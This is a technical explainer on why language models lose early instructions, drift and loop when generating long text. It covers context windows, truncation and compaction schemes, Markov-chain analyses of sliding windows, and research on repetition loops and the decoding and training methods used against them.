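# Generating text past the context window: how language models lose early instructions, drift and loop

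## How a model keeps writing when its window is full

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces a short piece that could come next, adds that piece to its input and runs again. The chat programs ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write this way, as do coding agents, in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. When a long conversation, story or programming job exceeds that limit, the surrounding software has to delete or shorten part of the history before the model can continue.

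When a model generates long output, it tends to stop following an instruction from the start of the session, drift off the subject, or repeat itself without end. Sometimes the cause is that earlier text is no longer in the input. But all of these failures also occur while the whole history is still there, so it helps to know exactly what the input contains at each step.

### Tokens and probabilities

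At each step, a model adds a piece of text called a token. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words take several tokens. For Google's Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60–80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can use.

At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If s(i) is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of token i is

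p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. In an invented example, the text so far is "The harbour was quiet and the boats were", and only three tokens are possible. At temperature 1, "still" has probability 0.6, "empty" 0.3 and "gone" 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "still" approaches 1. When the temperature is set to exactly 0, the software picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

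Users of current products often cannot choose the temperature. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only permitted value. OpenAI removed the setting from the Realtime API, its interface for voice programs, and Bakkum (2025) explained in *Developer notes on the Realtime API* that low temperatures had not made the audio responses deterministic anyway. Much of the early work on repetition loops used greedy decoding, so its results may not apply to products that never use it.

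Each token the software chooses becomes part of the input for the next step. Conversations work the same way on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to the model as independent and stateless, so to continue a chat, a developer adds the model's last answer and the user's new message to everything before them and sends it all again. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, but the earlier tokens still count as input and customers still pay for them. The model has no record of the chat besides this input. OpenAI notes that even the "memories" ChatGPT carries from one chat to another take up room in it.

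To avoid recomputing the whole text for every new token, the software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the KV cache (named for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers it holds for each token). Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it, so if something near the beginning changes, everything after it must be computed again. Providers also reuse stored results between requests and charge less for the reused part. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by Earendil, the company that makes the coding agent Pi, explains that when Pi shortens the old history, the stored results for the recent turns become useless because the same tokens now follow a different beginning. Cutting a history therefore costs money, which influences how often products do it.

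### The context window

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It covers the input, the output and, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning.

The leading models of late 2026 have windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. The Gemini 4 models have 1,048,576, according to AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions, which equates a million tokens with roughly 750,000 words. Models that anyone can download tend to have smaller windows. Google's Gemma 4 26B, for example, has 256,000 tokens, according to TypingMind's *Gemma 4 26B*.

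Many people work with far smaller windows than these. In the Gemini app, Google allows 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and 1 million on more expensive ones. For ChatGPT, AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan* (2026) lists 27,000 tokens for free users, and on the $20 plan 54,000 for quick answers and 256,000 for answers with reasoning, figures it took from OpenAI's price list in September. A 60-page PDF of about 30,000 words would overflow ChatGPT's free window on its own. ChatGPT's own instructions and reasoning also take up part of the window.

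The largest windows fill up as history accumulates, because the cap on output is far too low for a single reply to fill them. Coding agents fill them fastest, since every file they open and every error message they receive is added to the history. Quality can also suffer well before the limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, which suggests that a bigger window does not by itself prevent the failures of long text.

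### What the software does at the limit

The simplest response is to stop, which is inconvenient but obvious to the user. On Anthropic's API, a recent Claude model's reply ends when it reaches the limit, and the API returns a code indicating why. OpenAI's text API rejects an oversized request with an error by default, according to reference text a developer quoted in the forum thread *Conversations API*. In the ChatGPT app, some conversations end with a notice that they have reached their maximum length.

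When the window is full, the software can drop the oldest text to make room for more. A developer in another forum thread, *Documentation issues*, did this with two lines of code that delete the first message as long as the messages plus room for a reply exceed the limit. Repeated at every step, this is a sliding window. OpenAI's voice interface does it by default. The model that Bakkum described has a window of 32,768 tokens and reserves up to 4,096 for its reply, so deletion begins when the input reaches 28,672. Developers can have it delete a fifth of the window at a time, which invalidates the cache less often. The small chat program Percy Chat also drops the oldest text, at about 12,000 tokens on its free plan. Its *Message length and context limits* explains that users can't see the trimming because the full conversation stays on their screen. ChatGPT usually drops the oldest text too,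 if AI Toolbox, an outside vendor, is right. With some models of the early 2020s, removing the very first tokens did far more damage than the loss of their content could explain.

Deletion can also start earlier than the documentation implies. In the April 2026 thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that OpenAI's automatic truncation setting cut any input above about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, on models with much larger windows. This is one user's report, but it shows why the advertised window size is poor evidence of how much of the input a model received.

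A less drastic method keeps the opening and drops the middle. The library reference *Class RealtimeTruncationRetentionRatio* specifies that, in OpenAI's voice interface, the option to delete a larger share at once applies only to what comes after the instructions, so the instructions remain. Text that the software keeps in the window, or puts back after every cut, is pinned text. Descriptions of OpenAI's text interface conflict. ammario (2025), a developer who added the automatic setting to a coding program, described it as dropping items from the middle of the conversation, while the reference text in both forum threads has it dropping them from the beginning. An opening instruction might survive a cut from the middle but would not survive one from the beginning. Anthropic deletes more selectively, automatically removing the model's reasoning from earlier turns and letting developers clear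 out old tool results, such as the contents of files the agent has finished with.

Coding agents mostly use compaction, which replaces old history with a shorter version. Earendil says Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and its own Pi all do this. When Pi's history nears the limit, Pi keeps about the most recent 20,000 tokens, usually 5 to 20 turns, unchanged. A model, which may differ from the one doing the work, condenses everything older into a structured summary with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions. The session continues from Pi's standing instructions, the summary and the recent turns.

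The Claude app also summarises earlier messages if the user has switched on code execution. Developers who use OpenAI's models can set a threshold at which compaction starts. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the result includes an encrypted item that people are not meant to read. The chat program TypingMind replaces roughly the first 70% of a conversation with a summary that it encourages users to open and check. Summaries sometimes leave out a rule that the user laid down, and nobody can spot the omission in an encrypted item.

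The last option is to start a new chat with a short summary of the old one. Keboola's *Kai Now Handles Long Conversations Automatically* describes how Kai, the data company's assistant, summarises the discussion and moves the user to a fresh chat. ChatGPT users can do this by hand. Digital Today advises them to ask for a summary and a starter prompt before the chat reaches its limit and to paste the result into a new one, but cautions that some subtle context may be lost. Restarting is similar to compaction, but it usually drops the recent turns as well, leaving the model with only the carried-over text from the old chat.

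### A worked example

Suppose a model has an 8,000-token window. The user opens with a 500-token instruction, and each later message and reply together add 300 tokens. After n of these exchanges, the text is 500 + 300n tokens long. Whenever the total passes 8,000, the software drops the oldest tokens one at a time.

| Exchange | Total text | Dropped so far | Left of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
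| 25 | 8,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 26 | 8,300 | 300 | 200 |
| 27 | 8,600 | 600 | 0 |

The instruction and all the exchanges fit in the window through exchange 25. By the end of exchange 26, only the last 200 tokens of the instruction remain. If the cut falls just after the word "never", what remains of the prohibition reads as an order. By the end of exchange 27, the whole instruction is gone, along with the first 100 tokens of exchange 1.

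With the same numbers, software that deletes whole messages removes the entire instruction at exchange 26, because the instruction is the first message. Software that pins the instruction still has it at exchange 1,000, and the remaining 7,500 tokens always hold the latest 25 exchanges. With compaction, whether the instruction survives depends on where the user put it. In Pi, a rule in the standing instructions stays outside the summary, but a rule typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it.

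The model's behaviour doesn't necessarily change as soon as the instruction leaves the window. At exchange 27, the window still holds more than 26 exchanges' worth of output that complies with the instruction, and because the model works by continuing text, it may well keep to that pattern for some time.

### Loss, drift and loops

The samples below are invented. In each one, the opening instruction asks for a present-tense story about a lighthouse keeper who is never named.

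Loss means that the output breaks an instruction which it followed before:

> The keeper climbs the stairs and trims the lamp.
>
> Thomas climbs the stairs and trims the lamp.

Drift is a gradual move away from the original instruction, subject or style. Each step is small, and it shows only when a reader sets an early line beside a much later one:

> The keeper watches a single boat come into the harbour.
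>
> The harbour board reviews its mooring fees every spring.

A loop is output that repeats the same span, or the same few steps, without making progress. In a coding agent it might consist of opening a file, running a test, getting an error and opening the same file again. In a story it looks like this:

> The keeper climbs the stairs. The lamp is out.
>
> The keeper climbs the stairs. The lamp is out.

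These definitions describe the output without specifying its cause. "Thomas" could appear at exchange 27, after the instruction has left the window, or at exchange 10, while the full instruction is still there. The sentence would look the same, so only a record of what the window held can distinguish the two cases. In both, the model stays fixed while its input changes. Training new models on the output of older ones can also degrade text over successive rounds, but that is a different process because it changes the models.

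## From 1948: generators with a fixed memory, and what mathematics says about them

A sliding window gives a model a memory of fixed length. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked with text generators of this kind, with memories of one or two letters, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He needed a mathematical description of a source that produces English, so he generated some English text by hand.

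To generate text with a memory of one letter, Shannon opened a book at random, picked a letter and wrote it down. He then turned to another page, read until he met the same letter, and wrote down the letter after it. Repeating this makes each letter follow the one before it about as often as it does in real English. He used the same method with a memory of two letters and with a memory of one word.

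| What each choice depended on | Beginning of Shannon's sample |
|---|---|
| Overall letter frequencies only | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| The last letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| The last two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| The last word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

Shannon noticed that the samples hold together over about twice the range the method takes into account. Ten consecutive words of the last sample, "attack on an English writer that the character of this", could come from an ordinary sentence. But the sample has no topic, because a one-word memory cannot hold one. Within about thirty words it moves from the attack to a method for letters and then to a problem. Text can therefore be fluent from one phrase to the next even when nothing of its beginning is left in memory.

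Shannon described his generators as Markov processes, or Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. One of his examples uses three letters, and the state is the last letter generated. If that letter is A, the next is B with probability 4/5 or C with probability 1/5. If it is B, the next is A or B, each with probability 1/2. If it is C, the next is A with probability 1/2, B with probability 2/5 or C with probability 1/10.

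The influence of the first letter fades quickly here. A never follows itself, and it follows each of B and C half the time, so if a(n) is the probability that letter n is an A, then a(n+1) = (1 − a(n))/2. A text that starts with A gives 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, and one that starts with C gives 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375. Ten steps after the start, the probabilities of an A are 0.334 and 0.333. In the long run A makes up 9/27 of the text, B 16/27 and C 2/27, whatever the first letter was. Mathematicians call these long-run probabilities the stationary distribution.

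In some sources, the start affects the text however long it runs. Shannon also described mixed sources, whose states fall into separate parts with no way from one to another, so a text that begins in one part stays there. Other sources alternate between groups of states in a fixed order, so the letter at a given position always reveals something about the start.

### The window as a state

A language model with a sliding window is also a Markov chain, whose state is the whole window rather than the last token alone. The window determines the probabilities of the next token because the model receives nothing else. The software then appends the new token and drops the oldest, which produces the next state. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes n-gram models this way. These models are the direct descendants of Shannon's method and predict each token from a fixed number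 of tokens before it. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves the result for language models in general.

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K the length of the window. Each of the K positions can hold any of V tokens, so there are V^K different full windows. Pakniyat (2026), who analyses language models using control theory, gives V = 50,257 and K = 1,024 for GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. That makes about 10^4814 full windows. With a window of a million tokens, the count would have millions of digits.

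Zekri and colleagues state the equivalence in their Proposition 3.1. They also count windows that are still filling up, so a model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Each state can lead to only two states, one for each possible next token. Of the 14 × 14 = 196 conceivable transitions, 28 can happen, or one in seven. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K, the fraction is (V − 1)/(V^K − 1), which is tiny for a real model.

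Shannon could look up each transition in a book, but nobody could do that for a window of this size. Zekri and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 10^9632 possible transitions but was trained on 5 × 10^11 tokens. The model therefore has to generalise to windows that were not in its training data. We can learn little about how well it does so from the fact that it is a Markov chain, but that fact does imply that deleted text can affect later output only through the text still in the window.

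### Why greedy decoding ends in a cycle

With greedy decoding, the current window determines the next token and therefore the next window. There are only V^K full windows, so one of them must recur if the model keeps writing. The same text then follows it as before, and the output repeats forever. Pakniyat calls such output ultimately periodic. It may begin with text that never recurs, but it ends in a cycle no longer than the number of states.

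A small example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. The next token is 1 if the first and last tokens in the window differ and 0 if they match, an operation called "exclusive or" (XOR). The prompt is 001.

| Step | Window | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | 1 |
| 1 | 011 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 0 |
| 5 | 010 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 1 |
| 7 | 001 | 1 |

After seven steps the window is back at 001, so the model writes 1101001 over and over. From the prompt 000 it writes only zeros. The software has deleted every token of the prompt by step 3, but a million steps later the output still shows which of the two cycles the prompt led to. No two windows lead to the same next window under this rule, so anyone who knows the rule and the number of steps can work backwards from the current window to the exact prompt.

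Other rules do destroy the prompt. Suppose the next token is 1 only if the first and last tokens are both 1. Then 001 becomes 010, then 100, then 000, where it stays. Every prompt except 111 ends up there, and the window no longer shows which of these prompts it started from. So an instruction can still have an effect after it is deleted, but whether it does depends on the model as well as on the cut.

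This proof is a poor explanation of the loops researchers later observed in real models. GPT-2 small could write about 10^4814 tokens before it had to repeat a context window, and the observed loops start far sooner.

Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can loop even when they have access to the whole text. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* that if such a model never stops, its output ends in a loop in which no token occurs twice within one pass. The result depends on limited numerical precision. A computer rounds its sums, so adding more copies of the same number eventually makes no difference, and a longer history can have exactly the same effect as a shorter one. The models in the proof use a separate network to process the input and have no information about the positions of tokens, so the result does not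 transfer directly to products such as ChatGPT.

Greedy decoding is also less predictable in practice than in the proof. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that greedy decoding is deterministic only if the model's weights, the prompt, the numerical environment and the decoding settings stay fixed. An agent also receives text from outside the model. Pakniyat treats a tool result as a jump to a new state that the model does not control. A new error message could get a coding agent out of a cycle, while the same message every time might keep it there.

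### Random sampling and the fading prompt

At any temperature above 0, every token has a positive probability, so the software eventually draws a token that breaks any loop. Zekri and colleagues also proved the stronger result that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which does not depend on the prompt (Proposition 3.2).

Once the window is full it stays full, so the shorter states don't affect long-run behavior. Any full window can turn into any other in exactly K steps, because the generator can produce the new window's K tokens one after another. Unlike the states in Shannon's mixed sources, these states therefore cannot split into separate parts. A window that contains one token K times can also be followed by itself, which rules out a fixed period.

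If the model writes for long enough, then, the probability of finding any particular passage in the window is the same whether the user asked for a story about a lighthouse or a tax return. Proposition 3.3 limits how long this can take. For n of at least K,

|P(i → j in n steps) − π(j)| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here i is the starting window, j is any window, and π(j) is the probability of j in the stationary distribution. The term ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down, which is the number of complete windows of text the model has written, and ε is the smallest probability with which any full window turns into any other in K steps. If ε is large, the prompt's influence must fade fast, but if ε is close to 0, the right-hand side stays close to 1 for a very long time and the bound puts almost no limit on how long that influence can last.

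The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the window holds three, and a fair coin decides each token. Then ε is 1/8, and after 30 tokens the bound is 0.75^9, or about 0.075. But the prompt stops mattering after three tokens, when the last of it has left the window.

Zekri and colleagues tested the theory on a very small GPT-type model with the 14 states counted above. They trained it on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was odd or even. At temperature 2, the chain took about 30 steps to reach its stationary distribution. At temperature 1 it took about 300, and at 0.2 it still had not reached it after a million.

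The temperature formula explains why the differences are so large. If one token is ten times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is about three times as probable at temperature 2 and 100,000 times as probable at 0.2. At a low temperature, the model almost always follows the most probable path and hardly ever makes the unlikely choices that would erase the influence of its starting point. Randomness therefore breaks loops, but it also speeds up the loss of the prompt's influence.

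The toy model's stationary distribution gave almost equal weight to the windows that had occurred in its training data and little to the others. Zekri and colleagues expect the same tendency in large models. If so, a model that wrote without end would drift from its instructions towards text typical of its training.

### What the theorem leaves open for real models

For real models, ε is so small that the bound is useless. From any given window, the probabilities of all V^K windows K steps later add up to 1, so the smallest of them cannot exceed 1/V^K. For GPT-2 small, that is about 10^−4814. Even if ε were that large, the model would have to write more than 10^4816 tokens before the bound fell to one half. Zekri and colleagues drew their curves for real language models using an ε of 10^−6, which is impossible for models with vocabularies and windows of this size. A real prompt may fade much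 sooner than the bound requires, but it would take experiments to find out.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) fits a far coarser Markov chain to conversations, in which each step is a round rather than a token. For most combinations of model and dataset, the distance to the stationary distribution fell below 0.01 only after ten rounds, and it shrank most slowly on a dataset about refusals. Ten rounds is a plausible length for a chat, so this estimate is more informative than an astronomical bound. However, the chain assumes that the current state captures everything relevant about earlier rounds, whereas a real model with the whole conversation in its window can still respond directly to the first message.

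Common decoding methods also break the assumption that every token has a positive probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. If "still", "empty" and "gone" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, top-k sampling with k = 2 never writes "gone". Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) groups both with greedy decoding, since all three consider only a subset of the vocabulary. If enough transitions are missing, the chain can split into separate parts, and the prompt can then permanently determine which part the text is in.

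The missing token may be the one that ends the text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, treats the end marker as an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. If the marker has a positive probability in every window, a model with a sliding window is certain to stop eventually, and most replies stop long before any stationary distribution could matter. But *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model that always stops under ordinary random sampling but can run forever when the software draws only from the most probable tokens. This can happen because the end marker may never be among those tokens, even though the model always gives it a positive probability.

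Even when the theorem applies, it concerns the limit of endless text, and people stop much earlier. Until then, as with the XOR rule, text written under an instruction can preserve part of it after the instruction is deleted. For example, the lighthouse story can stay in the present tense. A ban on naming the keeper is more easily lost, because a story without a name looks the same whether the name is forbidden or hasn't come up yet.

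Pinned text changes the chain. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) includes a fixed prompt in every state, along with the most recent tokens. Each prompt then has its own chain, whose stationary distribution can still depend on the prompt even if the effect of all other earlier text fades. The model may still fail to follow the pinned text.

Compaction does not remove the limit on the number of states. If the software always passes on a summary of bounded length, as in later work that trains models to continue from such a summary, there are only finitely many possible inputs. But when storage outside the window can grow, two identical windows can lead to different continuations. The state then has to include the stored text, so V^K no longer limits the number of states.

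### How a model with a small window can be a universal computer

The conclusion can be reversed if the model has unlimited storage. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) proved that a language model can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and no system with a fixed number of states can do everything a Turing machine can. This is compatible with the earlier result because they changed how the software feeds text to the model.

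An ordinary sliding window sits at the end of the text, so each new token enters it immediately. In the altered version, the window starts at the beginning of a long input and moves forward, while the software adds the model's output to the end. The text in between is a queue that the model will read later.

The difference shows up even with a window of one token and a model that only copies what it reads. Given the text ABCDE, an ordinary sliding window contains only E, so the model keeps copying E and produces ABCDEEEE. With the altered rule, it reads A first and adds A to the end, then does the same with B, and eventually produces ABCDEABCDE. This is also a loop, but it keeps all five letters, even though the window never holds more than one.

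If the model adds one token for every token it passes, the queue stays the same length. Schuurmans and colleagues show that this is enough to simulate a linear bounded automaton, a computer whose memory is limited by the length of its input. To match a Turing machine, the model must sometimes add two tokens in one step so that the queue can grow. The resulting system is a version of a Lag system, which Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

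To show that an existing model could do this, they translated a universal Turing machine, one that can simulate any other, into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each rule reads two symbols and writes one or two. They then found one set of standing instructions that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly under greedy decoding. Every computation of this machine is a sequence of these steps, so the model can run any such computation in full if it gives the same answers each time. No general method can predict whether such a computation will ever stop, and greedy output is no longer guaranteed to end in a cycle.

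Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the system to 1,857 rules and repeated the demonstration with Meta's Llama 4. They also repeated it with untrained models with random weights, by training separate networks to translate the symbols into inputs and the outputs back into symbols. So this ability does not come from learning language. They conclude that when a language model fails at a task, it is because the right prompt has not been found, not because the model is unable to compute the answer.

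That conclusion is too strong for an ordinary long chat. In the experiment with Llama 4, the software puts the instructions at the front of the window again at every step, and the model needs to read only two symbols of the queue at a time. In a chat with a sliding window, the model needs to read more than that, and the program drops the opening instruction along with all the other old text and never goes back to it. Lewandowski and colleagues note that universal computation requires unbounded memory. A coding agent that saves notes to a file and reads them later is closer to their set-up, but it has to save the user's instruction and open the right file when the instruction matters.

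## 2019–2022: Text that repeats itself without end

Greedy decoding must eventually end in a cycle, and GPT-2 often reached one within a paragraph. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages, at most 40 tokens each, and had it generate up to 200 more. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of 5,000 continuations ended in a loop, defined as a phrase repeated at least three times at the end of the text. Only 0.28% of human-written texts ended this way.

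Each opening and its continuation totaled at most 240 tokens, which fit within GPT-2's 1,024-token window. The software had not cut any earlier text, so truncation did not cause these loops.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but the resulting text isn't always the most probable overall. Beam search comes closer by keeping several partial continuations and extending the most probable ones, but it looped too. When GPT-2 Large used beam search to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over.

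| How the software chose tokens | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| (Text by people) | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Random sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 12.38 means that the model gave the tokens of human text a geometric mean probability of about 1/12, compared with 2/3 for greedy text. A program that always searches for probable text avoids the improbable words that people regularly use.

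### Nucleus sampling

Plain random sampling almost never looped, but the text made little sense. One GPT-2 continuation about stranded whales included a made-up bird called the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tens of thousands of lowest-ranked tokens, which are each very improbable but together have a significant chance of being picked. If that chance is 5% at each step, a 200-token text will contain about ten of them, and each one becomes part of the input for everything after it.

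Their remedy, nucleus sampling, removes the least likely words at every step. In the harbour example, "still" has probability 0.6, "empty" 0.3 and "gone" 0.1. With p set to 0.9, the software adds up the probabilities from the most likely word down until the total reaches 0.9, which happens at "empty". It discards "gone" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.9, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. Then it picks one of the two words at random, using these new probabilities.

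The number of candidates changes from step to step. If "still" had a probability of 0.95, it would be the only candidate left, whereas top-k sampling with k = 2 would keep a second word however unlikely it was. Holtzman and colleagues found that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) showed that discarding every token below a certain probability can guarantee that the remaining ones are all possible in real text, which gives a theoretical reason why such cuts work.

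Nucleus sampling brought both the amount of looping and the perplexity close to those of human text. It also scored highest, at 0.97, on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, closely followed by top-k with k = 640 at 0.94. However, the text still drifted from its subject, again with all of it in the context window. In the whale story, the nucleus-sampled version began to confuse whales with birds and went on to write about birds.

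### A bad decoding rule or a badly trained model?

Holtzman and colleagues thought the decoding rule caused the repetition. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing is not the most probable writing. Searching for the most probable text is therefore the wrong goal, and a more thorough search produces worse writing. They also doubted that larger models trained the same way would fix this.

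Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed the repetition to how models are trained. For their best evidence, they gave a model passages from Wikipedia and recorded only its top prediction for each next word, so it never continued from its own output. The predicted word had already appeared among the previous 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the actual next word. The model therefore overpredicted repeats even when all the preceding text was written by humans, so its probabilities were wrong before any decoding rule was applied.

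Standard training raises the probability of the correct next token and does nothing specific about bad alternatives. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for them:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the tokens c that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69α to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds 0.01α. Training therefore mainly lowers the probability of repeats that the model is likely to produce.

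Welleck and colleagues then added a second stage of only 1,500 updates. The model continued 50-token openings by 100 tokens, and training penalised every token in a repeated phrase. With greedy decoding, the share of four-token sequences that were repeats fell from 44.2% to 28.3% after the first stage and to 5.8% after the second, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity on real text rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. On GPT-2, the second stage alone reduced repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%.

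The comparison with nucleus sampling was less clear. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model's text in 59% of pairs, which was not a statistically significant preference. A smaller group of language researchers had a significant preference for it, choosing it in 83% of pairs.

Both diagnoses are well supported, because each group removed most of the repetition by changing one thing. Later results suggest that better training is the more thorough cure. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need protection against repetition, even with greedy decoding, and credits advances in training. This doesn't contradict Holtzman and colleagues, whose doubts were about more training of the standard kind. However, loops came back in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

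### How one repetition leads to the next

Neither diagnosis explains why a loop continues once it starts. Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles. Then they took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and repeated each one 100 times in the model's input. This let them compare the probability of the same token from one copy to the next.

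A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of over 90% of its tokens, for all three kinds of text. The probabilities kept rising with almost every further copy until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even with the random strings, so it does not depend on the sentence making sense.

When a sentence was probable to begin with, its probability rose faster with repetition and reached a higher ceiling. This helps explain why greedy decoding, which writes sentences of this kind, is so prone to loops. When Xu and colleagues let the model write freely, it got stuck on a sentence about a lunar crater, and the probability of the word "located" also rose with each repetition.

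Xu and colleagues attribute the repetition to a shortcut the model learns. If "I love" was followed by "oranges" earlier in the text, copying "oranges" after the next "I love" is usually a safe guess. Names and set phrases do recur in real articles, so copying improves the model's predictions during training. Whole sentences almost never recur back to back (0.02% of the time in the Wikipedia data), but the model applies the shortcut to them anyway. The paper does not identify what inside the network causes this.

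These loops happen only when the earlier copies are still in the model's window. The retained text is the problem, and a longer memory gives the model more copies to continue from. With a sliding window, a long enough loop also pushes out everything else, including the instruction.

### How a random sampler gets trapped

Random sampling can leave a loop at any token, but this becomes less likely as the probabilities of the repeated tokens rise. Suppose that every token in a ten-token sentence has the same probability, which rises with the number of copies already in the text. To repeat the sentence, the sampler has to draw all ten expected tokens in a row.

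| Copies so far | Probability of each token | Probability of another full copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 or more | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Greedy decoding is stuck from the first row, because a token with probability 0.70 is always the top choice. A random sampler usually escapes the loop. Its chance of going from one copy to five is 0.028 × 0.35 × 0.74 × 0.90, or about 0.7%. But after five copies, it will write about 99 more on average before it escapes. If the token probability had stayed at 0.70, the chance of reaching five copies would have been less than one in a million.

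At a risk of 0.7% per sentence, the sampler has a roughly even chance of entering a loop at least once in 100 new sentences. These numbers are made up, and real models may be much safer. In tests by Xu and colleagues, top-k and nucleus sampling produced almost as few repeats as people do, but the continuations were only 100 tokens long, so a rare loop had few chances to start. Lowering the temperature makes loops more likely because it raises the highest probabilities further. That fits the results for GPT-2 Large, where reducing the temperature to 0.7 increased the share of loops under top-k sampling from 0.78% to 8.86%.

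### Training a model to leave the loop

Xu and colleagues trained the model on the kind of text that had exposed the problem. Their method, DITTO, takes a sentence from the training data and repeats it until the text is 1,536 tokens long, the most the model could take. For each token after the first copy, the loss is

−log(1 − |P(n) − λP(n−1)|),

where P(n) is the token's probability in copy n. The loss is smallest when P(n) equals λ times P(n−1). With λ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after that. Half of the training updates used such texts and half used ordinary ones, so that the model would still learn to repeat names and phrases where it should.

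After DITTO training, a sentence's probability fell with each repetition instead of rising. With greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the share of repeated four-token sequences from 44.2% to 22%. Perplexity on real text improved from 25.68 to 24.33. Unlikelihood training removed more repeats, but its outputs often had little to do with the opening, and judges preferred DITTO's in 65% of pairs. Unlikelihood training also didn't stop self-reinforcement. When Xu and colleagues put repeated sentences in that model's input, their probabilities still rose.

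Models trained with DITTO still repeated themselves much more than people, who repeat only 1.1% of four-token sequences. The method's effect also depended on the length of the training texts. When Xu and colleagues used repetitive texts of only 150 tokens, the model resisted loops in short outputs, but the probability of repetition began to rise again in long ones. Tests on short samples may therefore miss looping in very long output.

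### Repetition penalties

Most people who run a model cannot retrain it, so they change the scores just before the software chooses a token. *CTRL* (2019) introduced the repetition penalty, which takes the score of every token already used and divides it by a number θ. It recommends a θ of about 1.2 with greedy decoding. In this first version, dividing by 1.2 lowers a score of 6 to 5, as intended, but raises a score of −6 to −5, which makes the token more probable. Programs now multiply negative scores by θ instead, so −6 becomes −7.2.

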